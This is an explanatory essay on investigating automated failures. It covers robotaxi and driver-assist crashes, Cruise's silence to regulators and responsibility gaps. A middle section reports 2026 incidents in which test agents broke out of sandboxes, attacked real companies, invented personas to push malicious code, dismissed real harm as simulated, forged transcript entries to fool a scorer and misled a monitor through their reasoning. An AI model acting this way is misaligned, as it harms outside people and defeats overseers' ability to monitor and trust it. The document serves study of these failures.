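2. It concluded that she had hit the side of the car, when she had hit the front.
3. The design treated this side impact as less serious, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
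4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place as a suitable one to stop.

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, and a wheel began to slip. The mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered a fallback that stopped the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

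Nobody was in the car, so it had either moved on its own or been directed by Cruise's remote staff. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Cruise later confirmed to California officials that the car had moved on its own.

Exponent found that the network had recognised the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, but did not explain why in its conclusions. A steady "pedestrian" label would not have prevented the dragging, because the collision software responded to anything that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. To prevent it, the software needed her correct position.

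The Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian is harder to judge. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also wrote that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, because the Nissan struck her more than two seconds before the Cruise car did.

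Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the 0.78-second figure to argue that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. He also criticises the car's earlier behaviour. It sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then tracked her as she stood in the path of the Nissan. Exponent reports that the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

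Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The Nissan's impact was a necessary cause, but the dragging also would not have happened if the automated vehicle had not misread the collision. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

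### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a woman before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's team planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In the meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging.

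The video kept freezing or going blank during the NHTSA meeting, and Cruise's own staff agree that the officials did not see all of it clearly. Cruise sent NHTSA the file that afternoon but did not mention the dragging in its first two written reports to the agency. The company showed journalists only a version that ended before its car hit the woman.

Exponent timed the car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but nobody could establish how much of the crash video Cruise showed the California department the next morning. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the whole video, but one shared the department's recollection, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter.

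Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The finding about intent is therefore less secure than the finding that Cruise failed to speak up, which Cruise's own messages and meeting notes confirm.

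California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The chief executive later resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from March 2026, examines two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road for hazards. In February and March 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people.

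The NTSB established from the Ford's data that the driver in the San Antonio crash had been using BlueCruise. According to Collision Repair Mag, investigators found that neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered just before impact in both crashes.

In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB found that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It linked the distraction to overreliance on the hands-free system. The driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which Ford's design allowed. The finding of probable cause explains why the driver did not stop and why the car was going so fast, but not why its software failed to brake for the stationary cars ahead.

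The NTSB asked for better driver monitoring, changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding, stronger federal standards for the safety features of such systems, and requirements for recording crash data. A camera that detects a driver looking at a phone is useful regardless of why the software missed a stopped car.

### Whether the missing explanation mattered

None of the NTSB's six recommendations after Tempe depended on knowing why the network had mislabelled the woman. The Board asked NHTSA to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars. It asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed a company's plans for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

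Uber could make its repairs without knowing why the software had mislabeled the pedestrian. The company made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. These changes made a wrong label less likely to lead to a death. Koopman's main lesson from the crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian is similar. A car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should at least wait for remote staff before it moves.

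The gap mattered more for deciding whether Uber had fixed the recognition problem itself. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This is good evidence about that one scene, but without knowing why the old version had failed to recognise her, nobody could say in which other scenes the new one might fail. If the bicycle was the problem, Uber needed to test the software on people pushing prams and shopping trolleys too. If the problem was her dark coat or the angle of her approach, it needed quite different tests.

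It also matters more when a car has no driver. At Tempe and in the BlueCruise crashes, investigators could recommend closer supervision of a person who was supposed to be watching. In a driverless car, other software has to catch the network's mistakes, and it needs a source of information separate from the network's. Cruise's collision software detected an impact but located it using tracking data that no longer showed the woman's true position. The fallback that finally stopped the car used wheel speeds, so it worked even though the software never recognised that a person was underneath.

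## Finding out what a language-model agent did and why

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash describes no attempt to rerun the recognition network on edited sensor data. In 2026, investigators ran many experiments of this kind on language-model agents that had attacked real companies and people during tests. They also had the reasoning that the model wrote out as it worked, which a car does not provide, but much of the difficulty was in deciding how far to believe it.

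### The incidents

All the attacks happened during cybersecurity tests. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, because they want to measure what the model can do.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported a fourth in September. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noticed unusual traffic leaving one of their test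 systems.

| Tester | Model | What the agents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | About 700 agents |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | 1 run |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | 4 runs |
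| Anthropic | An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | 1 run |
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a stranger's machine after failing to end its task | 1 run |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people | 10 runs |

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

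AISI's August *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

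AISI listed several contributing causes: the task was hard, a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible by permitted means, the agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

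### Anthropic's four methods

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic used four methods to investigate that kind of uncertainty at length.

They started by reading the chain of thought, which covers the whole run and needs no experiment. But the experiments with planted hints showed that models do not write down everything that affects their output.

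They also asked the model follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point and inserting a question, such as whether the systems were real. The answers depended on the wording. A general question like "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from a direct question about the internet.

Resampling means running a language model many times from one point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see what changes its actions. Another model graded the results and sometimes simulated the replies from outside computers. This method does not rely on the model's own explanation of its actions, but the edited text and simulated replies may not resemble the original situation closely enough. The reruns also start after the model has already taken harmful steps, which may encourage it to take more.

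Finally, the researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps". The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up claims, and the lens gives scores only for single words.

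Anthropic trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is questionable because both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, and the company had already made a mistake in July by relying on such a report.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The Mythos 5 incident lasted about 1,880 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. By about action 70 it had decided to publish the malicious package, and it succeeded at about action 1,400. Throughout the incident, the model usually called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

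The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

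This comparison is less damning than it looks because the model in the incident had read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, and the copies had not. A person who had read that prompt would also have had some reason to think a realistic website was simulated, at least at first. The copies were also asked directly, unlike the model, but that alone cannot explain the gap, because when the model did take a position, it chose "simulated" more than 98 per cent of the time.

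The model's answers to follow-up questions make this excuse less convincing. Just after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent of answers, against 13 per cent).

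When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent when the researchers challenged it.

Resampling tested whether the model's stated belief had much effect on its behaviour. The table gives the results near the decision to publish and near other harmful actions.

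| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but still went ahead in about 45 per cent |
| Added one line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet | The model never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
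| Added a reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the step | The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns |
| Added the same reminder one, two or three turns earlier | The model stopped in 55, 45 and 40 per cent |
| No reminder | The model never stopped |

So signs that a target was real changed what the model wrote but did not clearly change what it did. Its beliefs may still have mattered, since somebody who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a target was real could write "this might be real" and carry on. But that would be reckless, and recklessness is one of the two faults Anthropic identified. The other is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

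The fading effect of the reminder suggests that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. Momentum may also have made the model worse at interpreting new evidence.

The activations add little evidence. At 234 actions, the chain of thought explicitly described the environment as simulated, and at 44 of these the autoencoder's description of the activations included a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic regards such results as inconclusive on their own. In some of the autoencoder's descriptions of the follow-up answers, the model was building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated at the time, so the autoencoder may only have been describing that text.

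### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. The main evidence that they believed this was that they repeatedly wrote it in their chain of thought. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matched what their developers intended.

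In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had published the July account quickly, before running most of the experiments. It still did not conclude that Mythos 5 had lied. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, although some of its answers contradicted each other and so could not all be honest.

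The experiments also undercut Anthropic's suggestion in July that newer models might behave better. Anthropic had pointed to the internal research model, which had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of reruns.

A chain of thought can mislead an automated monitor as well as a human reader. Anthropic tested a monitoring system in which another Claude model reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI responded to its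 own incident by scrutinising its agents' chains of thought, tools and actions much more closely. Anthropic's result suggests that a monitor should judge the actions before it reads the reasoning behind them.

### AISI's later reports

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the software project. In its own assessment, published the same day, Anthropic judged that the model had gone severely beyond its task and behaved dishonestly (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

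In September AISI had reported on simulations of similar attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out the attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so newer models do not always behave better.

### Does resampling meet the but-for test?

The but-for test asks whether one particular action would have happened without A. By resampling, investigators learn how often such an action happens with A and how often without it. Judea Pearl, who helped to devise the definition of actual cause discussed earlier, also worked on the link between these two questions. His probability of necessity, $PN$, is the chance that an action that did happen would not have happened without A. If the model takes the action in a share $p_1$ of reruns with A and a share $p_0$ without it, then

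$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

For a system that always does the same thing in the same situation, $p_1$ and $p_0$ can only be 0 or 1, and the formula gives the same answer as the but-for test. For a language model, it usually gives a range. Here A is something missing from the original transcript, which the researchers added.

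| What was missing | Model | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | $PN$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder of scope just before the step | Mythos 5 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| A reminder of scope three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| A notice that access was forbidden | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 23% | 67–100% |
| Clearer signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | About 45% | About 45% | 0–100% |

If the reruns are a fair guide, a reminder at the right moment would have had a 90 per cent chance of stopping Mythos 5 at that step. Under Ladkin's strict rule, the lack of a reminder would still not count as a necessary cause.

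The last row shows how an average can hide opposing effects. Clearer signs that the situation was real might have prevented the behavior in some runs and provoked it in others, leaving the overall rate unchanged. That seems unlikely, but the rates alone cannot rule it out.

Opus 4.7 shows how useful the method can be. The model had recognised that its target was a real company, and adding evidence of this did not change its actions, but information about permission did. It had assumed that it was allowed to attack any system that it could reach and that had the right name, and it questioned this in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. A notice in the target's output that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it touched the system from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining contact was reading pages or data. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero. An engineer who had read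 only the July account might have tried to fix the problem by making the model better at recognising real systems, which it could already do.

One reason for caution about such figures is that the edit may do more than the researcher intended. When the researchers added a statement to the research model's reasoning that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. But even a neutral insertion raised the rate from 5.5 to 14 per cent, so adding any text may have had some effect.

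The reruns were also short. Researchers who added signs that the situation was real followed Mythos 5 for only five turns, whereas in the original run the model took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and publishing it. An edit that stops the model for five turns shows that its next step would have been different, but the model might still have returned to the plan an hour later.

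The third problem is that the chances of stopping at different points may be related. If the research model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever made it continue once would also make it continue the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

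Resampling therefore comes close to the but-for test for a single step, if investigators have the original model and a transcript showing what it read. Resampling is much weaker evidence about a whole incident.

### The search for a cause in training

Even a perfect set of reruns would not explain why Mythos 5 was disposed to act this way. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for recent models but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour because a website was simulated, as the websites in training were. These cases were concentrated in faulty exercises where the intended solution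 was unavailable.

Anthropic did find a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting this. The exercises seemed to make the model lazier, and employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now considers a mistake.

A later experiment supports this view. Researchers branched off from the released model's training midway through and trained another version with a wider set of such exercises. In simulated tests, this version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment applies a but-for test to training, though it shows an effect on a general tendency and not on the July incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,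 has called for more work of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to remove specific parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour.

In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But whenever the newer models took such an action, they had correctly written that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. If awareness explains the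 improvement, the models may do worse in real use than in these tests.

### The Hugging Face attack and its altered transcripts

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. From 7 July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a stated weakness in a program to obtain a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that the flag cannot be obtained that way in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

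OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up work. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew quickly on 11 July.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate every flag without solving the task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. According to their written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as one of their reasons. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

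Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Rerunning the agents after telling them how OpenAI would really score them would have tested whether the false belief about the scorer caused the attack. METR could not do this because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The explanation therefore rests on what the agents wrote, the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. That evidence is somewhat stronger here because hundreds of agents gave similar reasons and then did work consistent with them.

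The belief also led agents to tamper with the evidence. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace a command's real output with a false one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests. It saw no sign that, by 13 July, agents had managed to rewrite earlier parts of the real transcripts, though this was a goal for many of them. METR warns that it could have missed subtler changes.

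The agents that explained their tampering said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record misleads whoever reads it. The agents had also shown that a transcript is not a secure log if the agent can interfere with the system that produces it.

A transcript with these false entries still showed what the model had read, because the agents could not use the technique to see output that was missing from the transcript. Investigators could therefore use it for resampling, since the model would face the same text again. But they could not trust it to show what the computer had done, and for that they would need records the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

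METR checked the completeness of its records in a similar way, by picking 100 messages at random from the period and looking for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Most transcripts had small gaps, so its records covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

### Automated failure attribution

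Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. One answer is automated failure attribution, in which software reads the log of a failed task and identifies the agent and the step at fault.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for the decisive error, which they defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose a hospital uses three agents to handle appointments. One misreads a patient's request for a later time as a cancellation, the second cancels the scan, and the third approves the change. Correcting any of these steps might have saved the appointment, but the misreading is the decisive error because it came first. This definition is a but-for test with an added rule for choosing the earliest of several causes. The rule is convenient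 for scoring software, but the hospital might learn more from asking why the third agent approved the change.

Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the agent and step at fault. Language models identified the agent with at most 53.5 per cent accuracy and the exact step with at most 14.2 per cent. Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* raised accuracy on the step to 47.5 per cent for logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3 per cent for more complex, hand-built ones. Its method has a model infer why a step happened, propose a correction, and predict what would have followed. *AgenTracer* corrected steps in failed runs and reran them to find the decisive error, then used the results to train a small model to find such errors. Rerunning gives better evidence than predicting the outcome, but it requires a working copy of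 the system.

These scores come from 2025 and from logs much shorter than those of the Hugging Face attack, so METR's experience is a better guide to how far investigators could rely on automated analysis in 2026. METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents found patterns and passages for the investigators to check, work that METR says would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available. But one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of the errors for a while, and METR expects that others remain.

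The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

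## Who is responsible when a decision passes through many hands

Investigators can establish how a failure happened without settling who must answer for it. In the attack on Hugging Face, they reconstructed much of what about 700 agents did, but an agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job. People or companies have to bear that kind of responsibility, and which of them bears it depends partly on what "responsible" means.

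### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the many meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. He claimed that the storms were responsible. A court held him legally responsible for the deaths, and he was morally responsible for them too.

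*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's distinctions by analysing statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where A can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and O can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence.

| Sense | Meaning | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | A was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce O |
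| Role | O is one of A's tasks or duties | The duty should be clear, suited to the setting, achievable and compatible with A's other duties |
| Legal liability | The law can punish A for O or make A pay | For negligence, A owed the victim a duty of care and broke it, and this caused harm that the duty covers |
| Moral | A must justify O and may deserve blame | A caused O, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result; for blame, A also fell short of a duty or a standard of care |

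On this account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties. It is not a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot choose to act differently. Being a cause is not enough for liability or blame. The storms, for example, helped to sink the ship but were not legally or morally responsible for it.

Before a failure, role-responsibility supports trust more than the other senses of responsibility do. A passenger can rely on an airline partly because particular people have the duty and the means to inspect the aircraft. The other senses matter mainly after a failure, when people want to know what to repair, who owes them an explanation and who must pay. Possible liability also gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, but only if the company expects that someone could trace the harm back to it.

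Safety engineers are wary of blame because it discourages staff from reporting mistakes. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, therefore treats moral responsibility as answerability. People are answerable for something if it is reasonable to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. An engineer could be answerable for a design that harmed someone and still show that it was the safest one available.

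### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it operates, in ways that its maker cannot predict and its operator often cannot supervise.
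3. So neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for some of the things the machine does.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Responsibility for an ordinary product is easier to divide. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The user knows what to expect from the instructions, written or understood, and so has control. Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it was installed. Matthias thought that society would not give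 up such machines, so it would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers would be unfair, because they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they no longer control what it chooses, much as parents do not control their grown-up children. Blaming the officer who sent it would also be unfair if the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

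### Replies to the argument

The first premise is too strong if it requires control over each outcome. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire cannot control where every shell lands, but accepts the risk by giving the order. Sparrow agrees, and says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery in this respect. Similarly, the lift's manufacturer could not have foreseen that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have foreseen that some people would wait too long, and could have limited waiting times.

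Matthias replies that a statistic about how often lifts perform well doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible when one occurs. But it does help to decide whether it was reasonable to put the lift into service. In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may matter more to someone the lift has harmed.

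Sparrow thinks future weapons will differ from artillery because they will make choices. He compares them to child soldiers, who choose their own actions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects his argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. One can put the objection as a dilemma: either a machine makes genuine choices and should answer for them, or its behaviour comes from the choices of the people who built and deployed it. The example of child soldiers suggests a middle ground, but a commander who gives a child a rifle has done something terrible, whether or not he controls where the child aims it. The example therefore supports holding people responsible for deployment at least as well as it supports a gap in responsibility.

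The second premise applies best to systems that keep learning while in use. The network in the hospital triage example has frozen weights, so its developer could have tested it on records with missing values before any hospital used it. People are also often ignorant because of their own choices. A hospital that does not store the inputs to each score may never find out why a patient had to wait, but it is responsible for not storing them. Otherwise, hospitals could avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, says that regulators can presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing, which would give both a reason to keep it.

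Someone can also take responsibility for a machine without controlling everything it does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for the actions of autonomous military robots. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility. Both proposals could ensure that somebody has to explain a death and accept the consequences, but they work less well for assigning blame. If a robot bombed surrendering soldiers, a general who had accepted responsibility for it in good faith would be less guilty than one who had ordered the bombing.

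Even if everyone behaves responsibly, some harm will remain that nobody deserves blame for. This is also true of machines that do not learn. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that responsibility gaps can be valuable, since they spare people unfair blame and the burden of making hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues disagree, and want to reduce the gaps so that people can learn from mistakes and nobody is put at risk of unfair blame.

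None of these replies helps much if nobody can find the person who deployed the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns about AI agents that have no identifiable owner. For example, people might trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner dies. A rule that every agent must have a registered owner, and a successor if that owner dies, would help someone harmed by such an agent more than a theory of control would.

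### Many hands

In most real failures, it is hard to assign responsibility because too many people were involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her analysis for machine learning.

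No single person at a software company makes all the decisions about a product, and different groups of engineers write different parts of it. The finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware it runs on may also be at fault. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, collect the data, choose among the trained models and monitor the one they choose. Developers also often start from a model that many people at another company built.

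Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability. People treat software errors as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The excuse that errors are inevitable has become more plausible, because even a good trained model makes some.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting skin cancer that is supposed to be 94 per cent accurate. If it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected the mistakes. If it performs much worse, they may blame a bug, although the real reason might be negligence, or patients who differ from those in the training data. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough and that the hospital needed no further check on the other 6 per cent. Those decisions need justifying even if nobody could have predicted which patients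 the system would misdiagnose.

When a decision passes through many hands, it can be hard to find out who is responsible, but this does not mean nobody is. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through a chain of models and data is a technical problem that engineers can solve. Tracing is easier if each company has recorded what it supplied and what it changed.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to trace, blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, but may have had little control over what happened.

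One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped giving the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

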